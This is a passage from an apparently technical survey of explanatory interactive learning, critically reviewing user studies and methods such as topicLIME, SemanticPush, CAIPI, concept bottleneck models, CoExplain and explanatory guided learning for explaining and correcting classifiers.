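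On average, 53.3 per cent of people preferred the topics, but the share varied widely between reports (standard deviation 28 percentage points), so the appeal of the topics seems to have depended on the report. People who chose the topic explanation were more likely to say they generally liked groups of related words, and slightly less likely to say they liked having more bars. These general tastes accounted for only 11 and 2 per cent of the variation in their answers, respectively. The link with liking more bars barely reached statistical significance ($p = 0.049$), in an analysis that apparently treated several answers from one person as coming from different people.

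The second study tested whether people could predict the classifier's output, because preferring an explanation does not show that it improves understanding. The 29 participants, six of whom had taken part in the first study, first saw five reports with the classifier's predictions. They then read 15 more reports, five with words from LIME, five with words from topicLIME and five with no explanation. For each report, the participants chose which of four subjects the classifier would predict and rated their confidence.

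The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people were right ($\chi^2(2) = 0.59$, $p = 0.75$) or how confident they were ($\chi^2(2) = 1.62$, $p = 0.45$), although Kiefer had expected topicLIME to improve both. People did about as well with no explanation.

This result is weak evidence against grouping, partly because the study was small, with at most 145 answers for each of the three conditions. If, for illustration, people were right 90 per cent of the time, the difference between two conditions would be uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction, even if all the answers were independent. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Kiefer notes that finding subtler differences would require larger samples.

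The task was also too easy. Kiefer used only reports that the classifier had filed correctly, so anyone who could tell what a report was about could give the right answer without knowing anything about the classifier. The gold mine report would have been a much better test, because a reader has to know how the classifier behaves to predict that it will file the report under "gold".

More importantly, the second study did not show anyone the groups. To test whether topicLIME selects better words, regardless of how they are displayed, Kiefer turned both explanations into plain lists. In Kiefer's illustration, the Bank Board report, the two lists share seven of their eight words, and LIME's has "follows" where topicLIME's has "loan". Such similar lists were unlikely to lead to different predictions.

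Both studies used logistic regression, a linear classifier, so there were no interactions between words for the groups to show. The studies therefore could not test the main argument for showing context, which applies to classifiers that use such interactions.

Participants in the first study saw the word groups but reported only which explanation they preferred, while the second study tested understanding but removed the groups. Participants did not correct a classifier in either study. The data support little beyond Kiefer's conclusion that people differ in what they like and that topicLIME should be available as an option.

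### Later tests with people

Later studies of grouped explanations have also measured understanding or preference, not corrections, but some used harder tasks. Sun and colleagues had people predict a classifier's output on beer reviews and AG News, the two tasks on which people had done worst without explanations. They compared ECO-Concept with three other methods that explain predictions through concepts:

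| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | AG News: correct | AG News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

All four methods improved people's predictions, so Kiefer's null result was probably partly due to the easy task. Confidence fell in six of the eight comparisons, even though people were right more often. However, the study compared concepts only with no explanation, not with a plain word list, so it doesn't show whether concepts help more than single words. People may also have guessed the answer from the explanation without understanding how the classifier combines its evidence. For example, if the explanation highlights the names of football teams, "sports"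 is an easy guess.

People can also form the groups. Boyle and colleagues had ten people divide texts into meaningful segments, and their tool then calculated weights for the segments. Four experts compared the results with two kinds of automatic grouping and found the human version most helpful in 64 per cent of cases, against 28 and 8 per cent for the automatic ones. The sample was very small, and again the study did not include a list of single words for comparison. But the result fits the problem with the gold mine report, since a person who groups the words of one particular text can keep "Forrest Gold" together.

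Research on images gives more reason for doubt. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, 240 people tried to work out which attributes of artificial images a model relied on. Those who saw a range of images with the model's predictions did better than those who received concept-based explanations. Examples of a model's behaviour may therefore be more useful than a summary of its reasons, at least when people can compare enough examples.

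The form of the explanation also matters once the words are grouped. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) compared three kinds of explanation based on image concepts: weights, conditions that are enough to produce a prediction, and changes that would alter it. People who received the conditions or the changes were better at predicting what the model would do with altered images than people who received the weights. For the two invented text models, such a statement would supply what the weights leave out, which is that "discount" alone is enough for a yes from the "either" model, while the "both" model also needs "rate".

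## Corrections that add or reweight concepts and rules

An editor who learns that the "either" model accepts "discount" alone still needs a way to make it also require "rate". CAIPI only lets the editor delete words. Kiefer and colleagues designed SemanticPush to accept constructive corrections too, so an expert can add a missing topic or change how much an existing one counts.

Constructive corrections are older than SemanticPush. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, a 2015 email sorter that let users add words and raise or lower their weights. It applied these changes directly because its classifier had an adjustable weight for every word. SemanticPush instead turns corrections into new training texts, so it can work with any text classifier.

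### From corrected topics to new texts

For each report, SemanticPush compares the topics that TopicLIME lists as counting for or against a subject in the classifier with the topics that the expert says should count for or against it.

If the prediction is right, SemanticPush looks for topics that the classifier uses but the expert does not list as reasons. It deletes those topics' words from the report, adds words from topics that the expert lists but the explanation lacks, and keeps the label. If the classifier uses only topics that the expert lists, SemanticPush makes no correction, even when the explanation lacks one of the expert's reasons.

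If the prediction is wrong, SemanticPush generates texts for both the true subject and the one the classifier chose. For each of these subjects, it starts with the report's own mixture of topics and changes it as follows:

| Topic in the classifier's explanation | Topic in the expert's list | Change to its share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| For the subject | For the subject | Keep |
| Against | Against | Keep |
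| For | Against | Keep |
| Against | For | Raise |
| Missing | For | Raise or add |
| For or against | Missing | Reduce to zero |
| Missing | Missing | Keep |

The third row is surprising because the classifier uses the topic in the wrong direction and SemanticPush makes no correction. Kiefer and colleagues note that this kind of error is hard to reverse and that the topic is still important.

To raise a topic, SemanticPush replaces its share $\theta_t$ with

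$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \lambda e_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the expert's weight for the topic and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the expert's general knowledge and the individual report. It then rescales all the shares so that they add up to 1, and draws words from the new mixture.

Suppose topics A, B and C make up 50, 40 and 10 per cent of a report. The expert considers A irrelevant, agrees with the classifier about B, and gives C a weight of 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value used in the experiments, A falls to 0, B stays at 0.4 and C rises to $0.1 + 0.38 + 0.005 = 0.485$. After rescaling, B makes up 45 per cent and C 55 per cent, so a new text of 60 words contains about 27 words from B and 33 from C.

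Most of C's new share comes from the expert's general weight and very little from the report, so the generated texts will tend to look like typical examples of their subject. Kiefer and colleagues warn that texts based only on general knowledge may be too typical to help the classifier much.

### Correcting the gold mine report

The classifier wrongly filed the report about the sale of Forrest Gold under "gold", so SemanticPush needs corrections for that subject and for "acquisition":

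| Topic | Weight for "acquisition" | Correction for "acquisition" | Weight for "gold" | Correction for "gold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger & Acquisition | 0.302 | Raise | −0.086 | Lower or remove |
| Assets & Deposits | −0.099 | Lower or remove | 0.383 | Raise |
| Key figures | – | Add | – | – |
| Foreign exchange | – | – | – | Add |

The example does not quite follow the published algorithm, which keeps a topic that already counts in the right direction. The difference may be small in practice, because when one topic is removed, SemanticPush rescales the others and their shares increase.

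A bigger problem is that the new texts may never combine mining with a sale, although this combination caused the mistake. The "acquisition" texts lose the topic with "gold" and "mining", and the "gold" texts lose "sold" and "acquisition". If SemanticPush removes these topics completely, only the original report, which is added to the training data with its correct label, shows that a report about the sale of a mine belongs under "acquisition".

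The corrections strengthen the link between takeover words and "acquisition", but also the link between mining words and "gold", so it is hard to predict which subject the model will assign to the next report about the sale of a mine. Kiefer and colleagues present the example only as an illustration, and "gold" is not among the subjects they list for their experiments.

### Tests with a simulated expert

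Experiments on Reuters reports and on AG News, which has four subjects, compared SemanticPush with plain active learning, ordinary CAIPI, and an extended CAIPI. The extended version also responds to wrong predictions, by generating texts from words in the misclassified text that support the right subject. Each test started with labels for 1 per cent of the texts and ran for 200 rounds, and each correction method could add ten generated texts per round.

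Kiefer and colleagues measured performance by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the reports on a subject and seldom assigns other reports to it. They averaged the score over the subjects, so small subjects counted as much as large ones. With XGBoost as the classifier, SemanticPush outperformed all three alternatives on both collections. It reached about 90 per cent of its final score after 50 rounds, which shows how early it made most of its progress but not how large its lead was.

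Ordinary CAIPI did not consistently beat active learning with labels alone, but the extended version did better. This suggests that responding to wrong predictions is useful even without topics.

With a support vector machine on the Reuters reports, SemanticPush was ahead only in the early rounds. The classifier soon performed nearly as well as the simulated expert, and SemanticPush then improved little. Kiefer and colleagues attribute this to incorrect corrections.

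They also checked whether the trained classifiers relied on the right words. Their reference list for each report contained the most important words according to a regression model, and the score was the share of these words that LIME also found:

| Test | Active learning | CAIPI | Extended CAIPI | SemanticPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, XGBoost | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.685 | 0.711 |
| Reuters, XGBoost | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
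| Reuters, support vector machine | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.796 |

SemanticPush scored highest each time, but only by one to three percentage points over active learning, and the paper reports no measure of variation between runs. The reference lists contain only single words, so a higher score does not show that the classifier combines words more sensibly.

### What the simulated expert knew

SemanticPush's simulated expert in these tests was a logistic regression model trained on the topic mixtures of all the labelled texts. Its F1 score was 0.74 on AG News and 0.71 on Reuters. CAIPI's simulated expert used words instead of topics and scored higher, at 0.85 and 0.80. SemanticPush beat CAIPI despite having the weaker expert, which is good evidence that its corrections transfer knowledge efficiently.

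The comparison with active learning is less fair because the simulated expert had been trained on thousands of labels, and its corrections gave the classifier some of that information. Plain active learning had no such source. By the end, the Reuters classifier could have been trained on up to 2,000 generated texts and only about 279 real ones.

A human expert could also bring knowledge from outside the training data, but would have to express it in topics. The regression model had a number for every topic and subject, whereas a person would have to decide whether "Foreign exchange" is a reason to file a report under "gold", and how strong a reason. A person may also be misled by a topic label such as "Loan and tax". This problem could not arise with the regression model because it used exactly the same topics as the explanation. The tests show that topic knowledge can be passed to a classifier,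 but not that people can supply it. Kiefer and colleagues planned experiments with human experts.

The tests also do not show that topics gave the expert useful context, because the regression model did not have to interpret the explanations. Topics helped because they provided a vocabulary for the corrections and were used to generate the new texts.

The texts SemanticPush generates are unordered collections of words. It draws each word separately after fixing the topic mixture, so "short" and "term" may both appear, but not necessarily together. Word order makes no difference to a classifier that only counts words, but a language model that processes words in order would be training on text unlike any it will have to classify. Kiefer and colleagues hoped to add a language model to check grammar and another program to detect unrealistic texts. Their claim that the texts stay close to real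 data therefore rests on the topic model's assumptions, not on a direct test.

### Correcting the concepts behind one prediction

In image classification, a person can correct named concepts such as "bone spur" or "black wing". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that predict such concepts first and then use only the concepts to predict the answer. In symbols,

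$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns an image $x$ into concept values and $f$ turns those values into an answer. One network graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 concepts, and another identified 200 bird species from 112.

The person sees the predicted concept values and can overwrite them. If the network has mistaken a blemish on the X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that value, and $f$ recalculates the grade. This is a constructive correction, since the radiologist can add a concept as well as remove one. However, it changes only the current prediction and not the network's weights. The network may make the same mistake on the next X-ray, so the exchange is not a mutual explanation unless the developers also train it on the corrections.

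Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist with a program that looked up the true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and a large gain required several of these group corrections.

The bird results are especially optimistic because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept values. If most crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labeled as having them. Each correct value therefore describes the species more than the individual bird, which makes it a strong hint at the bird's species. They acknowledge that they assumed experts never make mistakes in this test.

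Replacing predicted concept values with the true ones does not always help. In one version of the X-ray network, trained with much more emphasis on the grade than on the concepts, this slightly increased the error because $f$ had learned to work with values that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Newer systems still rely on simulated corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) imitates a user by replacing groups of predicted concepts with the true ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), simulated corrections raised accuracy from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5 to 83.2 per cent on birds. They fixed 61 per cent of the bird network's mistakes but also made 10 per cent of its correct answers wrong. A control test with mismatched concept labels indicated that the gain depended on the concepts'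 meaning.

### When people correct the concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated user with real people. Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a network that used 22 concepts. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a network whose concepts included the total value of their cards. Some players had an accurate network, and others had one the researchers had made worse by training it on a different design for aces and sevens. All the dermatology participants and half the blackjack players could change concept values with sliders and immediately see the new prediction.

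Seven of the 12 dermatology participants used the sliders, making 93 changes. Only 14 of these altered the network's diagnosis. In blackjack, 23 of the 52 players with sliders made 243 changes, of which 29 altered the advice.

The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate in the skin study and with the worse blackjack network, but this led to better predictions only with the blackjack network. The researchers had deliberately made that network misread cards, and anyone could see which cards were on the table. In the skin study, participants who used the sliders made the right diagnosis 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

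Furby and colleagues conclude that people and networks use concepts differently. A dermatologist may correct the feature that matters most to dermatologists but has little weight in $f$. The screen showed the concept values but not how $f$ combined them, so it left out the kind of context that matters for the "both" and "either" models.

Participants seem to have tried to find this context themselves. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the 93 changes in the skin study, and 160 of the 243 in blackjack, as adjustments rather than corrections of errors. The adjustments included intermediate values and repeated changes to the same concept, which suggests that people were testing how the prediction would change. Sliders can therefore collect corrections and also give context to the people who use them, but more than half of the players with sliders did not use them.

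The studies also came close to testing the effect of extra context. Half of the people with sliders saw highlighting that showed where in the image the network had found each concept. In the skin study, those with highlighting were right 81.7 per cent of the time and those without it 75.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.09$). Those with highlighting made 11 changes and those without it made 82. None of the 11 counted as a correction of an error. In the blackjack study, players with highlighting made 25 such corrections and players without it made 58.

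It is unclear whether fewer corrections were an improvement. People may have made fewer because the highlighting resolved their questions, or because it made the network's mistakes look more reasonable. In the skin study, two participants made almost 60 of the changes, so the difference between the groups may also reflect individual habits. The highlighting also didn't show how much a concept counted, only where it was.

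Furby and colleagues report a more encouraging result from an earlier study, in which people improved a recommendation system's accuracy by 20 to 47 per cent by editing the concepts in its profile of their interests. Human correction is easier in this case because users know their own interests best.

### Retraining a model to ignore grey

Correcting concepts can also change the model for later cases. Stammer and colleagues did this for images of simple objects by splitting the classifier into two parts. The first describes each object by its shape, size, colour, material and position, and the second uses these descriptions to choose a class. The explanation lists the properties that mattered, so it can show that the classifier relied on a cube being grey.

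The person can respond with a rule about one image, one class or all images, such as "never use the colour grey". Training then penalises the second part for relying on what the rule excludes. A rule can also state which properties should count.

The main test had three classes. The first was the earlier example of a large cube and a large cylinder, where the cube was always grey in the training images. The second contained a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere was always metal in the training images. The third had no misleading feature. In the test images, the large cube could be any colour and the sphere could be metal or rubber.

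When a simulated user gave an ordinary image classifier the exact outlines of the relevant objects, its test accuracy rose only from 70.3 to 70.8 per cent, because the outlines did not exclude the grey of the cube. When the simulated user gave the two-part classifier the true rules for the classes, its accuracy rose from 81.7 to 91.3 per cent. On a larger dataset with seven classes, however, outlines raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent.

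Stating the true class rules is difficult, and somebody who can do it could almost write the classifier by hand. The single rule about grey is a more realistic correction. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. The rule was correct for every class, so even a correct general rule can lower accuracy on some classes in ways the person does not expect. The results varied considerably between runs, so the exact size of this drop is uncertain.

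### Editing the whole rule

A decision tree shows which conditions matter and how they work together for every input. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that lets people edit such a tree and turns their edits into changes to a neural network.

CoExplain first trains a small tree to imitate the network. In the user study, the tree agreed with the network in about 97 per cent of cases. The person can insert, delete or change conditions, and the system converts the new tree back into a network. If $p$ and $q$ are 1 when two conditions hold and 0 when they do not, the network calculates "$p$ and $q$" as

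$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1)$$

and "$p$ or $q$" as

$$\min(1,\; p + q).$$

If $p$ stands for "discount" and $q$ for "rate", the first formula is the "both" model and the second is the "either" model. A person can see in the tree which model is in use and change it to the other, which CAIPI does not allow.

CoExplain can also improve the person's tree. It either adjusts only the thresholds, such as the age in "older than 38", or reorganises the whole tree. Training then balances accuracy on the data against similarity to the person's version, and the person decides how much similarity to require and which suggestions to accept.

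Chen and colleagues added these suggestions after watching 14 people edit rules without help. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, but they had trouble choosing thresholds. One participant, for example, wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was.

In the main study, 43 people from a university used one of three versions. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 could edit it, and 14 could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. Everyone worked on income, house prices and heart disease, and received a guideline rule for each topic. Each rule partly conflicted with the model because the researchers had derived the two from different parts of the data. In 20 cases per topic, participants guessed what the model would predict, first without seeing the tree and then while seeing it.

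| Result | Reading only | Editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses without the tree: income | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Correct guesses without the tree: house prices | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Correct guesses without the tree: heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Model's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
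| Edits separating the final tree from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

This is strong evidence that ordinary people can use an editable tree to change a model as they intend. The corrected model also shows its new reasons, so the exchange meets all the conditions for a mutual explanation.

The better guesses are harder to interpret because people who could edit were predicting a model they had largely written themselves. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Those who could only read were predicting an unfamiliar model that conflicted with the guideline they had just received. The study therefore does not show that editing helps people understand a model someone else has trained.

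It also does not show that people know which correction to make, because they got the answer from the guideline. Their edits made the model more accurate on the guideline's data but less accurate on the model's original data. Whether the edits improved the model overall depends on where it will be used. The gain on the guideline's data was large on average, but the overall difference between the three versions was not statistically significant and depended on the subject.

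Chen and colleagues estimate that labelling enough examples to match CoExplain on heart disease would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. They got this figure by using the guideline to label 148 cases and assuming 6.6 seconds per label. But copying a rule one has just been given is bound to be faster than applying it 148 times. A doctor who had to work out the rule first would save less time.

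All three groups saw the same kind of tree, so the study tested the benefit of being able to reply but not of context.

Other systems store edited rules differently. Teso and colleagues describe Overlay, which leaves the model unchanged and applies people's rules to its predictions afterwards. It works as a quick repair, but its results get worse when the rules differ too much from the model. FROTE instead generates training examples that fit the rules, and it can handle larger differences. In both systems, experts may write rules that contradict each other.

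### When the needed concept is missing

All these methods depend on a vocabulary chosen before the person made any corrections. Teso and colleagues distinguish faults in how a model combines its concepts from faults in the set of concepts itself. Reweighting can repair the first kind but cannot add a missing concept.

In SemanticPush, the vocabulary is the list of topics. An editor who realises that "gold" in "Forrest Gold" is part of a name cannot express this, because no topic separates the name from the metal. The developers could train a new topic model, but that would also change the other topics, and earlier corrections might no longer mean the same thing.

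Enlarging the vocabulary can give people more concepts than they want to see. Kiefer and colleagues had to use 100 topics for the Reuters tests, because a set chosen only for its coherence did not let the simulated expert classify the reports well enough. But Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. They also cite a study that asked people to name the concepts themselves. People's choices varied widely and worked less well in the model than concepts the model had identified.

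A concept bottleneck model can use only the concepts on its list. If the shape of a bird's tail distinguishes two species but is not on the list, the person cannot enter it and the network cannot use it. Developers can add a direct connection from the image to the answer, which lets the network use information that the concepts lack. But Koh and colleagues point out that the person can then no longer cleanly change a single concept, because the direct connection may also carry information about it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that networks which bypassed their concepts more, as a direct connection allows, gained less from correct changes but also lost less from incorrect ones.

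Stammer and colleagues' classifier can ignore grey because its first part already recognises colours. They trained that part in advance on images with known object properties and assumed it worked almost perfectly. If the misleading feature had been the lighting or a mark on the background, the person could not have named it in a rule.

CoExplain has the same limit. Its heart disease task used age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, so a participant who wanted to include smoking could not. Chen and colleagues suggest extracting concepts from images or signals and letting people edit rules about those concepts. They built a demonstration for heart traces, with features such as how long each part of a heartbeat lasts, but did not test it with people.

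People can extend the vocabulary by defining new concepts from existing data. Teso and colleagues describe a system that prompts an expert to judge whether an input, such as a prescription for the sedative lorazepam, contributes to the concept "depression". This works only if the data contain suitable inputs, and Teso and colleagues still consider finding an adequate set of concepts an open problem.

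With free text, corrections are not limited to a fixed list of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes each image in a caption and classifies the caption, so a person could in principle type in any missing detail. In a test on the classes the system confused most often, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. But a program chose each concept from those most typical of the correct class, so the additions hinted at the answer. The test did not involve people, who might add a true detail that the classifier has not learned to use.

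## What an explanation leaves out about the rest of the model and the world

Topics, concepts and rules can show how the parts of one input work together. Someone correcting a model may also need to know how it behaves on inputs they have not seen and which relevant facts it lacked. Even a good explanation of one prediction usually leaves out both.

### Mistakes the model never asks about

In explanatory interactive learning, people judge the model by the examples it presents, and active learning usually picks examples the model is uncertain about. Imagine a news classifier that has learned to file any report containing "rate" under "interest". It gives a report on the unemployment rate a 0.97 probability of belonging there, so active learning never selects the report and nobody corrects it. An editor reviewing the classifier's work sees borderline reports on central banks and trade instead,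 finds sensible words in their explanations and concludes that the classifier is nearly finished.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call this effect narrative bias. In their experiments, they compare the classifier's F1 score on the examples it presents with its score on separate test data:

$$\text{narrative bias} = F_1(\text{examples presented}) - F_1(\text{test data}).$$

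A positive value means that the exchange oversells the classifier.

To produce the effect, they scattered 941 blue points over a plane and placed 100 red ones in 25 small clusters among them. They trained a support vector machine to predict the colours by querying the labels of the points where its predictions were least certain. After 140 queries, it was still selecting points around the red clusters it had already found, where it did well, and not around the others. In the main tests, which ran for 100 queries, its average F1 score was 0.52 and its narrative bias was 0.34, so someone who judged it by its queries would have put its score at about 0.86.

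On 12 of 15 ordinary data sets, about subjects such as credit, heart disease and wine, however, the same strategy made the classifier look worse than it was, presumably because uncertain examples are harder than average. The risk of overselling arises when a classifier is confidently wrong about whole groups of cases, which Popordanoska and colleagues say is common when one class is rare or the data change over time.

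They also measured the bias from the labels alone. They expect explanations to similarly make a model seem better than it is, but could not easily check this because most data sets have no correct explanations for comparison.

### Letting the person look for mistakes

Their remedy, explanatory guided learning, has the person choose the examples. Each round goes as follows:

1. Fit the classifier $h$ to the labelled data.
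2. Summarise it with a short list of rules, $g$.
3. Show the person each rule with the examples it covers.
4. Ask for one or more examples that the rules get wrong, with the right labels.
5. Add these examples to the labelled data and start again.

The summary is the $g$ that minimises $M(h, g) + \lambda\,\Omega(g)$. As in LIME, the first term measures disagreement with the classifier and the second measures complexity, but here the disagreement is averaged over all the data rather than over the neighbourhood of one example. In the experiments, the summary usually had 5 to 30 rules. One rule, for hepatitis patients, predicted death for anyone aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with a value above 73 on a certain blood test. A doctor can judge such a rule without reading hundreds of patient records. In the news example, the rule "contains 'rate', so file under 'interest'" would reveal the mistake at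 once.

The person can correct only what the rules show. Let $h^*$ be the correct classifier, $g^*$ its summary, $L$ the rate of disagreement and $\rho$ the largest possible disagreement between a classifier and its own summary. Then

$$L(h, h^*) \;\leq\; L(h, g) + L(g, g^*) + L(g^*, h^*) \;\leq\; L(g, g^*) + 2\rho .$$

If summaries can differ from their classifiers on up to 5 per cent of cases, the classifier may still be wrong on 10 per cent after the person has corrected every visible mistake. Longer lists of rules reduce $\rho$ but are harder to read.

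Popordanoska and colleagues tested the method with a simulated user who knew all the right answers. In each of 100 rounds, the user picked one of the least accurate rules and returned a mistake that the rule covered. On the red and blue points, guided learning reached an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for questions based on uncertainty. Of the 15 ordinary data sets, it did better on seven, worse on seven and the same on one. They then planted confident mistakes in these data sets by reversing the labels in 10 of 100 clusters. With these mistakes, guided learning did better on seven, worse on five and the same on three.

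This result is weaker than the researchers' summary that the method matched or beat all its competitors on nearly every data set. On a set of speech sounds, for example, the method scored 0.63, while uncertainty-based questions scored 0.71. The method clearly helped with the red and blue points, which the researchers had designed to defeat active learning, but on average it made little difference elsewhere, even with planted mistakes.

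Popordanoska and colleagues also report that guided learning had the lowest narrative bias on every data set, but this follows largely from the design. The simulated user returned mistakes whenever it could find any, so the classifier's score on the chosen examples was often zero. In 18 of the 31 tests, the bias is exactly the negative of the test score. They acknowledge that a low value only means that the rules helped to find mistakes. It does not show that a person who read the rules would judge the classifier accurately, and someone who had been collecting mistakes might well underrate it.

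In another test, a less attentive simulated user picked the worst rule less often, with little loss of accuracy on the three data sets. But even this user never mistook a correct prediction for an error, which a person could easily do when a correct rule looks odd.

Guided learning also limits the person to replying with examples. They can't strike a bad reason from a rule, so the classifier has to work out what the examples have in common. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest alternating between the two methods, with local explanations in most rounds and a global summary occasionally or on request. That seems the better design, since few people would read 30 rules a hundred times, but they left it for later work.

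### Pairing explanations to prevent a misreading

A second explanation of the same prediction takes less effort to read than a summary of the whole model. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) proposes choosing the second explanation so that it corrects a mistake people are likely to make when reading the first.

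In one example, a program predicts a high risk of heart attack. Feature attribution gives cholesterol the largest weight, followed by blood pressure and exercise. These weights do not imply that lowering cholesterol would be enough to reduce the predicted risk, though a patient may conclude that it would. The program therefore adds a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would alter the prediction. Here the change is lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. From this explanation alone, a patient might conclude that cholesterol matters less than the other two factors, and the weights prevent that misreading.

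For ten types of explanation, Xuan and colleagues list what each one states and what it leaves out. They want the second explanation to add information without repeating much of the first, but also to share enough with it for people to connect the two. They express the new information as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and $I(X;Y)$ is its overlap with the first. In practice, nobody could choose a pair with this formula yet. The paper suggests rough substitutes for $H$, such as the length of the explanation, but gives no procedure for measuring the overlap.

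Xuan and colleagues argue convincingly against simpler remedies. A warning such as "this applies only to this patient" prevents one misreading, but an explanation leaves out far too much for warnings to cover all of it. Letting people explore the model freely does not ensure that they find what they need. Whether pairs work better is still unknown, because Xuan and colleagues left studies with people for future work.

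Both explanations in the heart attack example describe the same patient, so a doctor would still not know how the program treats others. Other pairs go beyond one case, such as when a house-price program shows that location matters most in general but size matters most for a particular house. But Xuan and colleagues advise against combining a counterfactual with the general importance of features, because people may not see how the two are connected. A person correcting a model has to make this kind of connection between a fault in one case and the model's behaviour in others.

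### What an explanation can add to a prediction

Complete knowledge of a model does not reveal its errors, because an error is a mismatch between the model's prediction and the right answer. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* derives two theorems from this. Here $f(x)$ is the right answer in case $x$, $g(x)$ is the model's prediction, and $E$ is an explanation computed from $g$.

The first theorem shows that an explanation can help a person work out what the model will predict when they see the case but not the prediction. The second shows that once they see the prediction, the explanation cannot improve their judgement of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, beyond what the prediction has already contributed.

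The second theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- The explanation comes only from the model, as it does with LIME and Shapley values.
- The model has no unused information that would improve its own prediction.
- The case is independent of the training data.
- The person has no knowledge of the task that links the explanation to the right answer.

In the proof, the case and the model together determine the explanation, so the explanation adds no information about the right answer beyond what they already contain. A person could benefit from it only by knowing which reasons tend to accompany right answers, and the last assumption rules that out.

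The paper illustrates this with an alien who sorts news reports without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but not whether the report is about sport.

Some invented numbers show what task knowledge adds. Suppose a classifier sorts posts into two classes and is right 80 per cent of the time. A quarter of its predictions rest on message headers and are right half the time, while the rest depend on the text and are right 90 per cent of the time. The alien sees which words the classifier used but has no reason to distrust the headers, so it can do no better than accept every prediction and be right 80 per cent of the time. A human reader who would sort 70 per cent of the posts correctly without help knows that headers are irrelevant. If this reader personally decides the posts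 in which headers determined the prediction and accepts the other predictions, the result is

$$0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.85,$$

which is better than either the reader or the classifier alone.

The theorem is almost true by definition, since it assumes away the knowledge that would make an explanation useful. It is useful because it shows what researchers have to state before they can expect an explanation to help. The person may know that a feature is irrelevant, like the headers, or that the model uses it in the wrong direction. For example, someone may reject a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend if the model treats education as raising the risk.

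Developers can also give the person the missing information. In a program that detects fake hotel reviews, the explanation could add that predictions relying on the word "Chicago" have been right 90 per cent of the time. This figure comes from comparing predictions with correct answers, so the theorem does not apply to it. Any developer with labelled test data could add it with little effort, and an editor would learn more from it about the model's other predictions than from another list of weights.

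The theorem does not prevent a person from correcting a model whose task they understand. An editor who knows how reports should be filed can foresee that a classifier relying on "rate" will get some of them wrong. Correction is harder when even experts may not know which reasons are good, as with the infected leaves that had no visible spots.

The paper also reports an experiment in which 242 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, a prediction, and the feature that had supposedly determined it. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B", which kept them from using most of what they knew about the task. This group agreed with 70.6 per cent of the predictions, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who saw the real names.

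Another comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Its 70 participants believed that education and age both tend to increase income, and that education matters more. They agreed with the same predictions 90.7 per cent of the time when the explanation named education and 83.6 per cent when it named age. People therefore check explanations against what they know. However, the researchers invented the predictions and explanations, and measured agreement without regard to accuracy. They state that the experiment does not directly test the theorems.

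### Adding background for non-experts

If people need knowledge that an explanation lacks, an obvious response is to print that knowledge beside it. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, a thesis on explaining machine learning to non-experts, tested this with a program that sets car insurance prices. The basic version of the screen had a card for each detail about the customer and the car, with its Shapley-based contribution to the price. A second version added three kinds of context:

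- an introduction to how the program calculates prices and how to read the cards
- a note from an insurance expert on why each detail can affect the price
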